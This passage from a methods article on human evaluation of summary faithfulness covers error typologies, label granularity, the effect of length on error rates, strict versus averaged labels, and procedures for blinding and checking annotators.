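|---|---|---|
| Relation | The action or relationship | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | The person or thing involved, or its attributes | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | A detail such as time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | After a sentence about the Ebola approval: "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." |
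| Discourse link | The order of events, or the cause | Scientists "have to show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus". |
| Out of article | Information that is not in the source | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammatical | Grammar so bad that the meaning is lost | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Relation, entity and circumstance errors occur within a single statement. Coreference and discourse-link errors usually involve more than one statement, so the one-sentence summaries from XSum contain almost none.

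Pagnoni and colleagues do not count minor grammatical slips as errors, but if bad grammar makes a sentence's meaning unclear, they treat it as a factual error because nobody can verify it. Durmus and colleagues would have discarded the same sentence before asking about faithfulness. Nonsensical sentences therefore raise a system's factual error rate under the first scheme but affect only a separate score under the second.

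Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries, from five systems on 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and four systems on 250 XSum articles. Three crowd workers annotated every sentence of each summary, with the whole summary in view so that they could spot faulty links between sentences. They marked each sentence as factual or not, and gave each non-factual sentence one or more error types. A sentence counted as wrong if most of the workers marked it as not factual, and a summary counted as faulty if it had at least one wrong sentence.

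Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The workers' kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the type of error, even counting only sentences that all three workers had called non-factual. The majority vote was more reliable than the individual votes. When an expert annotated 201 of the sentences, kappa between the expert and the crowd majority was 0.86 on whether a sentence was factual. Voting removes many individual mistakes, so the published rates of faulty summaries deserve more trust than a kappa of 0.58 would warrant. The breakdown by error type is less trustworthy, because workers who agreed that a sentence was wrong often disagreed about why.

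Overall, 60% of the summaries had at least one factual error (43% on CNN/DailyMail and 92% on XSum). The most common types were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. The pretrained systems BERTSum and BART had errors in 24% and 27% of their CNN/DailyMail summaries, but these two figures are swapped between the paper's text and its table.

### The same two systems under different definitions

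Pointer-Generator and Bottom-Up appear in several studies with different definitions of an error.

| Study | A summary is faulty if it | Pointer-Generator | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | has any of the seven types | 26.5% | 62.6% |
| Laban and colleagues | contradicts the source | 11% | 31% |
| Falke and colleagues | contradicts the source or adds to it | 8% | 25% |

The rates in FRANK are more than twice those in the Summary Loop study, but Bottom-Up is worse in every row. Huang and colleagues found the same ranking when they counted individual errors in summaries of 150 articles. Pointer-Generator with coverage had 16 intrinsic errors, and Bottom-Up had 68.

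FRANK's wider definition of an error explains part of the difference between the two studies' error rates. In FRANK, coreference errors made up 39% of Pointer-Generator's faults and grammatical errors 21%, and neither kind has to contradict the source. If the published shares are shares of faulty summaries, at most about 13% of Pointer-Generator's summaries had a relation, entity or circumstance error, which is close to the 11% in the Summary Loop study. The same calculation for Bottom-Up gives at most 43%, well above the Summary Loop study's 31%, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

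Falke and colleagues defined errors more broadly than Laban and colleagues but found lower error rates. The studies also used different articles, annotators and ways of combining votes, any of which could change the rates by several percentage points. An error rate from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for a system in another. To compare two systems, an evaluator should have the same people annotate both systems' summaries under the same rules.

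### Why grammar needs its own label

A single "error" label would hide an important difference between older and newer summarisers. Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, separated malformed sentences from misleading ones. A malformed sentence is ungrammatical, nonsensical or impossible to interpret, so it disrupts reading but doesn't create a false belief. A misleading sentence could give readers a false belief that the article alone would not. They annotated four systems' summaries of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two of the systems, Transformer-LM and BERTSum, used pretrained language models.

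| System | Pretrained | Malformed sentences | Misleading sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | no | 11% | 4% | 15% |
| Fast-Abs-RL | no | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Transformer-LM | yes | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| BERTSum | yes | 7% | 8% | 15% |

Pointer-Generator and BERTSum had the same error total, but BERTSum produced misleading sentences twice as often. A misleading sentence appeared in 12% of Pointer-Generator's summaries and 23% of BERTSum's. Lux and colleagues conclude that pretraining reduced grammatical errors but not necessarily factual ones, and they recommend giving misleading sentences more weight than malformed ones.

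Other studies confirm the improvement in grammar but disagree about faithfulness. Among the rewritten sentences that Durmus and colleagues tested on CNN/DailyMail, workers found BERTSum's meaningful 98% of the time and Pointer-Generator's 93%. BERTSum scored 95% for faithfulness and Pointer-Generator 70%. Pointer-Generator rewrote few of its sentences, so the faithfulness gap is smaller over its whole output, but BERTSum remains ahead. In FRANK, the two systems had nearly the same rate of faulty summaries. Pretraining made sentences better formed in both of the studies that measured this separately, but its effect on factual errors varied. Evaluators need separate labels for grammar and factual errors to see which has improved.

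Huang and colleagues also kept grammar separate in their scheme, PolyTope, which has eight types of error. Five concern accuracy: irrelevant additions, omissions, intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors, and turning a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The other three, repetition, wrong word forms and wrong word order, concern fluency. The annotator also marks which part of the sentence is affected, such as the subject or a number, and a fixed table converts the two choices into a severity of 1, 5 or 10 points. The summary's score is

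Score = 100 × (1 − total severity ÷ number of words)

A 50-word summary loses 20 points for misrepresenting the subject of a sentence and 2 for a wrong verb ending. With the table, annotators don't have to judge severity themselves, and the original labels remain available to anyone who prefers other weights.

Separate labels help only if they cover the errors that systems make. Huang and colleagues recorded no word-order errors and only two word-form errors in 1,500 summaries from ten systems. Nearly all the fluency errors they recorded were repetitions. Yet Laban and colleagues found many more grammatical errors in summaries from two of the same systems. One likely reason is that PolyTope has no fluency type for an unfinished sentence or a missing word. Lux and colleagues give the example "She suffered from rare disease progeria which ages the body at eight times", in which the system left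 out "the normal rate". Huang and colleagues describe a missing conjunction in one sentence as a grammatical problem that affects accuracy, but they record no fluency errors in the set that contains the sentence.

Grammatical errors are probably uncommon in the output of current large language models, but recent annotation schemes barely measure them. Sundararajan and colleagues' scheme has no category for grammar. Its catch-all category rounded to 0.00 errors per 100 words for both models, over about 82,000 words, but the annotators were looking for factual errors and may have ignored small slips. Song and colleagues' "Other" category combines grammar with poor style, repetition and irrelevance. They also cite an earlier finding that texts from several open models with seven billion parameters were generally fluent, although 76% to 86% of them contained a factual or semantic error. Neither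 study gives a rate for grammatical errors alone. A yes/no grammar label takes little time to add, and without one an evaluator has to assume that a new system's sentences are grammatical.

### Borderline cases

Some sentences are hard to classify under any definition. Lux and colleagues had three annotators apply their scheme to the same summaries and got a kappa of only 0.44. Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence contained an error at all. In 14 cases, at least one annotator overlooked a misleading sentence. In 20 others, one annotator called a sentence misleading and the other two accepted it, because they disagreed about whether the rewording kept the original meaning. Closer reading can prevent the oversights, but resolving the differences of opinion requires a written rule, preferably with an example.

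Inference is the most common difficulty. A reader of the bridge article can work out that a bridge shutting in June for eight months should reopen around February, so Maynez and colleagues' definition allows a summary to give that month. Rust in the cables makes "The bridge is unsafe" plausible, but the article does not establish it. Crowd workers in Pagnoni and colleagues' study often disagreed in cases like this, with some marking a relation error and others information from outside the article. One practical rule is to count a statement as supported only if the annotator can name the source sentences from which it follows without further assumptions.

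Rounded numbers are usually acceptable. Song and colleagues instruct annotators not to penalise rounded values, abbreviations or facts that are less specific than the data, so a summary could say that about 80 in every 100 people in Thailand had received a COVID-19 vaccine when the figure in the data was 79.51. But a less specific statement can also mislead. One basketball summary credited LeBron James with a double-double, meaning ten or more in two statistics such as points and rebounds, when he had a triple-double, which requires ten or more in three. The statement was literally true, but Sundararajan and colleagues marked it as an error, presumably because a reader would conclude that James had fallen short in the third statistic. A rule on rounding should therefore allow a vaguer figure only if it leaves the reader with the right impression.

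Summarisers also drop hedges, the words that limit how certain or general a claim is. Falke and colleagues list reporting hypothetical events as fact among the common mistakes. In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues count modality, or how certain or possible something is, as a circumstance, so changing "unlikely to be ready" to "will not be ready" would be a circumstance error. Some lost qualifiers matter less than others. An article used by Lux and colleagues said that the tennis coach Amélie Mauresmo would be around eight months pregnant during Wimbledon that summer. In the summary she "is eight months' pregnant with her first child". Dropping "around" is no worse than rounding, but changing the future tense to the present is an error because it misdates the pregnancy. The summary also adds "first child", which the quoted passage does not support.

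Pronouns without a clear reference are easy to overlook. A summariser that copies a sentence beginning with "he" or "it" may leave out the earlier sentence that explains who or what is meant. One summary in Lux and colleagues' study contained "It's a practice the Supreme Court has approved of for over a century", copied exactly from an article about prosecuting corporations, but nothing to tell the reader what the practice was. Lux and colleagues class such a sentence as malformed, but in FRANK it is a factual error. The evaluator has to choose one label for this fault, or it will be counted under both categories.

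Pagnoni and colleagues found that even explicit instructions did not solve this problem. When two workers marked a sentence with a coreference error and the third did not, the third had marked no error at all in about 70% of cases. Their explanation is that a worker who has just read the article knows whom the pronoun refers to and does not notice that the summary never names the person. Reading the summary before the article, as in the first step of the decision tree, should make the missing name easier to notice. The annotator should read the whole summary, though, because a pronoun that looks unexplained in one sentence may be clear from the sentence before.

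Background knowledge can make an annotator too lenient in the same way. One article in Lux and colleagues' study described Leicester City as continuing to fight for survival in the Premier League. The summary shortened this to "fight for survival". Two annotators understood that the club was trying to avoid relegation to a lower division and accepted the summary. The third objected that a reader could think the club's existence was at stake. Whether this is an error depends on the intended readers, so the instructions should describe those readers and state whether they will see the headline. CNN/DailyMail leaves headlines out of the source text, although many of its summaries are hard to follow without them.

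Outside knowledge can also affect how annotators treat additions. Sundararajan and colleagues mark "third straight victory" as not checkable if the data cover only one game, even though anyone could look up the earlier results, which is consistent with the faithfulness rule. But Huang and colleagues penalised a reference summary for writing "on Wednesday" when the article had "on April 1", on the grounds that the weekday required outside knowledge. If the weekday was correct, it should not have counted as an extrinsic error under their own definition. Testing the written rules on a few such examples before the study begins would reveal such conflicts.

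The hardest cases are statements that suggest something false without being false themselves. Song and colleagues label these "Misleading", a much narrower category than the misleading sentences in Lux and colleagues' study. In Song and colleagues' example, the data list a woman's occupation as television actor, but the text says she "used to be" one, which suggests that she has stopped acting or died. The three researchers' agreement on the number of misleading statements per text was 0.03, no better than chance, compared with 0.55 for incorrect facts. When they averaged the counts for each system, agreement on incorrect facts rose to 0.81, while agreement on misleading statements fell slightly below zero. Misleading statements were also rare, which makes agreement harder to measure. GPT-5.1 marked 35 misleading passages and 284 incorrect facts in the same 240 texts.

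Sundararajan and colleagues had similar trouble with subjective wording, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment". When a second annotator checked nine summaries, the two annotators agreed on 108 of 112 wrong numbers but on only 4 of 13 subjective phrases. The researchers had put subjective phrases in a separate category from wrong descriptions of events, so anyone who distrusts those labels can remove them and recalculate the error rate. The same approach works for misleading wording. If the annotators cannot agree on it in a trial round, the evaluator can leave it out of the error rate and still collect examples for the developers.

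## Yes/no labels, and whether to label summaries, sentences or phrases

After writing rules for errors, an evaluator must decide what the annotators will record. They could answer yes or no, give a rating, name the type of error or mark the wrong words. They could also judge the summary as a whole, or one sentence or phrase at a time. These choices affect how well annotators agree and how long the work takes, and they can change which system scores best.

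### What a yes/no label leaves out

With a binary label, annotators answer one question, such as whether the source supports everything in the summary. They can answer quickly, and the resulting error rate is easy to understand. The Summary Loop study used binary labels throughout. Binary labels also make it easier to pool studies. *TRUE* (2022) converted the annotations in 11 datasets to yes/no labels for whole texts, partly because many applications only need to filter out unfaithful text, and partly because systems were still at an early stage, so finer labels would add little. Current systems are much better, which weakens the second reason.

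A binary label discards the number, place and severity of the errors. For the article about the bridge, a summary with the wrong month for the closure gets the same label as one in which the council votes to keep the bridge open. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic errors in similar shares of the XSum summaries from Pointer-Generator (63.3%) and BERTS2S (64.1%), but their annotators marked 30% more words as extrinsic errors in Pointer-Generator's summaries (12,075 versus 9,302).

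Annotators can also miss rare errors, even when the question is clear. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had annotators answer yes/no questions about summary notes for 522 customer-support cases at Airbnb. The annotators' majority verdicts on truthfulness matched an expert auditor's in 92.9% of cases. But they caught only 46% of the cases that the auditor had marked as untruthful, and the auditor had marked only a third of the cases they flagged. These figures imply that the auditor found errors in about 5% of cases, so someone who approved every case unread would have matched the auditor about 95% of the time.

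### Ratings, categories and marked spans

A rating scale lets annotators record how severe an error is, but they may differ on what a 3 out of 5 means. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings with yes/no labels on 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Annotators rated each summary as a whole and also gave every clause a yes/no label, from which the summary's score was the share of clauses that passed. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 points for the ratings and 7.8 for the clause labels. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

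This comparison changed both the type of label and the amount of text. Averaging many small judgments also evens out individual mistakes. The study therefore supports labelling clauses in long summaries, but it does not show that a yes/no label beats a rating for the same piece of text.

Annotators can also pick the most and least consistent summaries from a set. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) found this method largely reliable, while the reliability of ratings depended on the scale and the dataset. But picking only ranks the summaries, and even the best one may contain an error.

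People agree less on the type of an error than on whether there is one, as the FRANK study found. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa) was 0.53 on whether a summary had any factual error and 0.56 on whether it had an extrinsic one, but only 0.19 on whether it had an intrinsic one. The drop was much smaller in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), which covers Arabic question answering and reports a kappa of 0.92 for yes/no labels, 0.86 for broad error types and 0.80 for narrow ones. Its reviewers were checking labels that experts had already assigned, which probably raised all three figures.

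*UniSumEval* (2024) first asks annotators whether a sentence has a factual error, and asks for the type only if the answer is yes. Disagreements about the type therefore don't change the error rate.

Grades for borderline cases raise a different question, which is where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had annotators mark unsupported passages in summaries from ten language models as unwanted, questionable or benign. A benign addition is unsupported by the source, but common sense or general knowledge backs it up, so a reader would accept it. Each summary took the worst grade that it received. The share of faulty summaries, and the model's rank among the ten, then depended on which grades counted as errors:

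| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (7th) |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7th) | 74% (7th) | 79% (5th) |

These models are old, and Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed, so the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary summaries. The change in rank is more informative than the rates, since Claude was ahead of Phi-3-mini if benign additions were acceptable and behind it if they were not. Annotator agreement was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from unwanted errors, but it fell to 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate class and benign additions counted as clean, so evaluators who collect these grades can't count on annotators to agree on the middle ones.

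Marking the exact words, or spans, preserves the most information but creates disagreements about where an error begins and ends. If a summary wrongly says that the bridge closes "in September", one annotator may mark the month, another the phrase and a third the whole sentence. In *RAGTruth* (2024), two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared the spans each annotator marked in answers to questions with those marked by a majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when any shared characters earned credit. Crowd workers may also mark too much, as they often did in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of hotel summaries.

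Span labels can be used to calculate the share of wrong words, but the result depends on the marking rules. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six span datasets and found that the marked spans tend to be the shortest wrong phrase in some and longer passages in others. The average share of wrong words in summaries ranged from 3% to 47% across the datasets. The summarisation systems also differed, so marking does not explain the whole gap, but the figures are not directly comparable. Spans are most useful for showing a developer or a second annotator where the problem is.

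### How length drives the error rate

Suppose each sentence of a summary is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A summary of k sentences is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Sentences in the summary | p = 3% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 14% |
| 8 | 22% | 34% |
| 15 | 37% | 54% |

Summary length can therefore reverse a comparison between two systems. A system that writes eight-sentence summaries and gets 3% of its sentences wrong has an error in 22% of its summaries, while one that writes three-sentence summaries and gets 5% wrong has an error in only 14%. To match that 14%, the first system would have to get no more than 1.9% of its sentences wrong.

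Real errors are not fully independent. A confusing article may cause several in one summary, so fewer summaries contain errors than the formula predicts. The formula can still be a good approximation. Lux and colleagues found that 4% of Pointer-Generator's sentences and 8% of BERTSum's were misleading. At those rates, the formula predicts that 12% and 22% of three-sentence summaries, about the usual length on CNN/DailyMail, would contain at least one misleading sentence. The observed rates were 12% and 23%.

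The summary-level rate suits a reader who wants to know how often a summary will contain a mistake. To compare how reliably two systems write, an evaluator should also report errors per sentence or per 100 words, or have both systems write to the same length. *AraHalluEval* (2025) adds a density score, based on the proportions of correct and incorrect facts, to compare summaries of different lengths fairly. Sentences also differ in length, and a system that puts five claims in each sentence has more chances to make a mistake. Krishna and colleagues split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation because many contained too much information for one judgment.

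### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

The formula assumes that one wrong sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Researchers who build benchmarks for automatic faithfulness checkers usually assume this strict rule too, although many benchmarks have only one label per summary. An annotator who reads eight sentences and finds one doubtful may still call the summary faithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow the strict rule or something closer to an average.

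Zhang and colleagues had no human labels for individual sentences, so they prompted five open large language models (LLMs), with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to judge each sentence. Each LLM judge gave a sentence a 1 if the source supported it and a 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues then combined the sentence scores in two ways. The strict rule takes the minimum, so a single 0 gives the whole summary a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one gets 0.67. They then calculated how closely each combined score correlated with the human label for the whole summary. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relationship.

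The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, and how many of the five judges had a higher correlation with the mean than with the minimum.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Average sentences | Minimum | Mean | Judges favouring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
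| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The mean did better with every judge on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. The results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm were mixed, and most of the differences were small compared with the margins of error of 0.06 to 0.10. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small difference does not rule out averaging. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean did better by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted a summary if at least half of its sentences were faithful.

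The argument holds only if the judges are accurate enough. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a correct eight-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, but the mean drops only to 0.88. Because judge errors distort the minimum more, the mean could perform better even if every annotator followed the strict rule.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much judge error the test can tolerate. Suppose that annotators follow the strict rule and that each sentence is faithful with probability f, independently of the others. A perfect judge's minimum then matches the human label every time, so its correlation is 1. For summaries of k sentences, the mean's correlation is

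√(k·f^(k−1) ÷ (1 + f + … + f^(k−1)))

With three sentences and f = 0.9 this is 0.95, so the minimum starts with only a small lead over the mean, and that lead can shrink to nothing as the judge makes more errors. If the judge's error rate is too low for that to happen, a mean that does at least as well as the minimum is evidence that annotators did not follow the strict rule.

The minimum should stay ahead if the judge's error rate is below 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% on AggreFact-Other and 50% on the other two benchmarks. To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges' labels differed from theirs on 10% to 29% of sentences, and every estimate was below its threshold. But the samples were small. On AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences were fragments that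 the researchers had to discard, which left only 28. Zhang and colleagues write that the 95% intervals were also below the thresholds, but their published intervals cross the threshold for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other.

The origin of the human labels is a bigger problem. HaluEval has the most clear-cut statistics, but no annotator judged its summaries. Its builders assumed that the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers to questions and other texts that are not summaries. About 61% of the AggreFact-CNN labels come from datasets in which annotators marked errors in individual sentences or phrases, and researchers later converted the marks to one label per summary. Researchers did the same for about half of DiverSumm, where annotators judged each sentence. Labels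 converted this way should follow the strict rule fairly closely, which may be why the evidence of averaging was weaker on those two benchmarks.

A manual check gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries with a "faithful" label in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. The researchers reviewed up to 25 from each benchmark and checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged:

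| Benchmark | Flagged sentences that were truly unfaithful |
|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 24 of 27 (89%) |

In one summary labelled faithful, Leicester City won consecutive matches against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the win over West Brom. Another contained a line from the web page telling readers to click for more Manchester United news.

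These cases show that some "faithful" labels are wrong under the strict rule, but not why. The annotator may have noticed the error and decided that the summary was good enough overall, or may have missed it. Missed errors alone would also make labels resemble an average, since an annotator is more likely to notice at least one error in a summary that has several. Clearer instructions could correct a lenient standard, but annotators would have to check more closely to avoid missing errors.

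The same pattern may occur within sentences. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human labels for each sentence, and used a language model to split each sentence into about five claims. The mean did better with all five judges on both datasets. In one sentence labelled faithful, a resolution passed unanimously, but the source established only a majority. However, the researchers confirmed an error in only 9 of the 20 flagged sentences they reviewed, so judge mistakes probably explain part of the result.

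Lenient labels distort the evaluation of automatic metrics, because developers usually choose the metric that agrees best with human labels. On AggreFact-Other, Qwen3-32B's correlation with the labels rose from 0.19 to 0.24 when each summary's score was the mean of its sentence verdicts rather than the minimum, although the verdicts were the same. A developer who chose the version with the higher correlation would get the more lenient one, which scores a summary 0.88 when one of its eight sentences is false. A system trained on lenient labels could also learn that an occasional false sentence is acceptable.

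### Labelling sentences and computing the summary's label

It is usually best to have people give each sentence a yes/no label, as in the FRANK study, and let a program apply the strict rule to the majority votes. Keeping the sentence labels as well lets the evaluator report the error rate per summary and per sentence, and lets a developer look up the failed sentences. *CARE* (2026) applies the same rule to medical summaries, where one unsupported sentence is enough to mark the document. Annotators can also choose between more than two labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) had annotators label each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and then grouped the labels into faithful and unfaithful.

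Taking the vote before applying the strict rule can give a different result from taking it afterwards. Suppose three annotators each flag a different sentence. If the program takes the vote on each sentence first, no sentence has a majority against it, so the summary passes. If the program first applies the strict rule to each annotator's labels, the summary fails unanimously. A study should state which order it used, and someone should recheck the summaries where the two orders give different results.

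The strict rule also multiplies false alarms. If an annotator wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, 15% of perfect eight-sentence summaries will fail. With a majority vote among three annotators who make such mistakes independently, the figure drops to about 1%. Sentence labels from a single annotator are therefore risky for long summaries.

Annotators who label each sentence can agree closely and still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three annotators labeled every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories, with a kappa of 0.85. Two other groups, who gave each summary a single label and worked under different instructions, had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.23, but they found real errors that the sentence annotators missed. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, then kills her for her heart. The summary described someone who dreams of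 finding love, and the sentence annotators did not catch the error. Annotators need to read the whole source before they start, and a final question about their overall impression would let them report errors like this.

The main drawback of labelling sentences or phrases is the time it takes. When annotators in Krishna and colleagues' study checked summaries of stories about 5,000 words long, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses and 41 seconds over all clauses. Annotators probably spent much of the early time getting to know the story, which they would also have to do to give one label per summary. At 116 seconds per sentence, three annotators would need about 58 hours in total to label 200 three-sentence summaries, which would cost roughly $870 to $1,160 at the $15 to $20 an hour that Krishna and colleagues paid. News articles are much shorter than these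 stories, so labelling their summaries should cost less.

Labelling a random half of the clauses saves money on long summaries. In Krishna and colleagues' study, the resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full labels did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. This shortcut suits an estimate of the error rate per clause but not the strict rule, because a summary's only false clause may be in the unchecked half.

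A single label is enough when the summary is one sentence long, as in XSum, because the sentence and the summary are the same. It can also work for a quick first comparison of systems that differ greatly, if their summaries are of similar length. In that case, annotators should look for any statement that the source does not support and copy out the first one they find. This is more specific than deciding whether a summary is "faithful", and it leaves a record that someone else can check.

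## Blinding, choosing and checking annotators

Annotators can be biased even when the rules are clear and the labels are well designed. An annotator who expects one system to do well may accept its doubtful sentences and reject similar ones from another system. Blinding reduces this risk by hiding information that could sway annotators. It does not prevent careless work, so evaluators also have to choose annotators well and check their annotations.

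### What to hide

| Information to hide | Bias it could cause |
|---|---|
| The system that wrote the summary | Annotators favour a system with a good reputation, or one they built themselves. |
| Automatic scores such as ROUGE | Annotators look harder for errors in low-scoring summaries. |
| Other annotators' labels | Annotators copy each other, so agreement looks higher than it is. |
| A language model's verdict, or the label the researchers expect | Annotators confirm the verdict instead of checking the source. |
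| The hypothesis | Annotators settle doubtful cases in favour of the expected result. |

Hiding a model's labels from annotators matters most when the annotators' own labels will be used to test that model. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), people checked an LLM judge that classified pieces of dialogue. They did not see the judge's labels or reasons, or know which model had written the text. If they had seen the judge's reasons, they might sometimes have agreed with it out of deference.

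Annotators should also not see the expected labels. The data for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) consist of texts edited to contain particular kinds of error. Two native speakers per language compared each edited text with the original, without seeing which error the edit was meant to introduce. They could also answer that the edit had introduced no error, so their labels tested whether the edits had worked.

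### A blinding procedure

An evaluator can blind a comparison of summarisers in five steps:

1. Remove identifying marks, such as system names in the text or file name, stock openings like "Here is a summary", and formatting that only one system uses.
2. Give each summary a random code, and draw new codes for every article. If one system is always "A", annotators who find errors in its early summaries may expect more of them later.
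3. Shuffle the articles, and the summaries within each article, separately for each annotator. Annotators know an article better by the time they reach its last summary, so a fixed order would treat the systems unequally.
4. Give the list that links codes to systems to someone who is not annotating.
5. Collect all the labels before decoding them.

*Deep Academic Survey* (2026) had experts rank survey papers written by automated systems. To hide which system wrote each paper, the researchers removed method names and file identifiers, labelled the papers A, B and C, and changed which letter stood for which system from topic to topic. They stored the key separately, shuffled the topics, and withheld automatic scores until the experts had submitted their rankings.

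Leaving information out of the annotators' files is safer than asking them to ignore it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged a language model's answers under two experimental conditions. The outside annotator's form left out the name of the condition and the result of an automatic filter, so the blinding did not depend on an instruction.

An output's form can reveal which system produced it. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three methods of listing the facts that a text covers or omits. They labelled errors in the methods' output for 50 samples, with the methods named "Method 1", "Method 2" and "Method 3" in a new random order each time. One method produced questions and answers instead of statements, so they had a language model turn these into statements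 before labelling. This conversion would be unsuitable for evaluating summaries, because rewording a summary could add or remove the errors that annotators are looking for.

Some questions can only be answered once raters know which system produced each output. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two raters scored machine translations of speech identified by numeric codes. After scoring, they learned which system was which and checked which major errors came from faulty speech recognition. These later judgments did not enter the accuracy scores, so the scoring remained blind.

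### What blinding cannot hide

A summary's text may reveal who or what wrote it. Pointer-Generator copied much longer passages than Summary Loop did, so the author who annotated their summaries blind could have recognised many of them by comparing them with the article. Length and style are clues too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports that five language models consistently used a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than human writers, followed the order of the source more closely, and condensed it less. The models' summaries also resembled one another, which makes a model's summary easier to tell from a person's than from another model's.

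Removing clues to a text's source can make the comparison unfair. For *LLM-REVal* (2025), people judged pairs of research papers, one written by a person and one by a language model. The researchers removed figures, appendices and references that might have revealed the author, but warn that this may have made some papers look incomplete, especially the human ones. Similarly, cutting all summaries to the same length would be unfair to a system that puts its main point last.

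Codes also don't fully blind an author who annotates, because the author knows which result would help the paper and can act on any guess about which system wrote a summary. Three of the 13 annotators for *LLM-REVal* were co-authors. If authors must annotate, outsiders should label some of the same summaries so that readers can see whether the authors judged their own system more leniently.

Outside annotators need to know less. The annotators recruited for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* weren't told how many systems they were comparing, or that one of the six summaries was a human reference. An evaluator can honestly describe the work as checking summaries for accuracy, and wait until the labels are in to explain which system was expected to win.

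To check whether blinding worked, an evaluator can ask annotators, once they have finished labelling, to guess which system wrote each summary and explain why. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. With three equally common systems, random guessing gets about 20 of 60 summaries right, and 28 or more would be unlikely by chance. A high score does not prove that the labels are biased, because annotators who have heard that one system is unreliable may attribute every faulty summary to it. A reason such as "it copied whole sentences" suggests that they recognised the system, while "it had a wrong date" suggests that they found the error first.

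### Does knowing the author change the ratings?

Experiments in other areas suggest that knowing a text's source can change how people rate it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, reviews several of them. In one, people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". In another, participants preferred AI-written answers when they did not know the source, but the preference dropped once they knew. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that readers rated poems lower when they learned that AI had written them, mostly for poems in the first person.

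The effect varied with the kind of text and the question. One experiment in the review found no change in trust in the text's quality, although readers thought less of the people who had used AI. These experiments all measured preference, quality, enjoyment or trust, and none tested whether annotators mark more errors in a summary when they know who wrote it. The effect could well be smaller for errors, because an annotator can check a date against the source but has no similar way to check the quality of a poem. Doubtful inferences and dropped hedges are harder to check than dates, so prejudice has more room to affect how annotators judge them.

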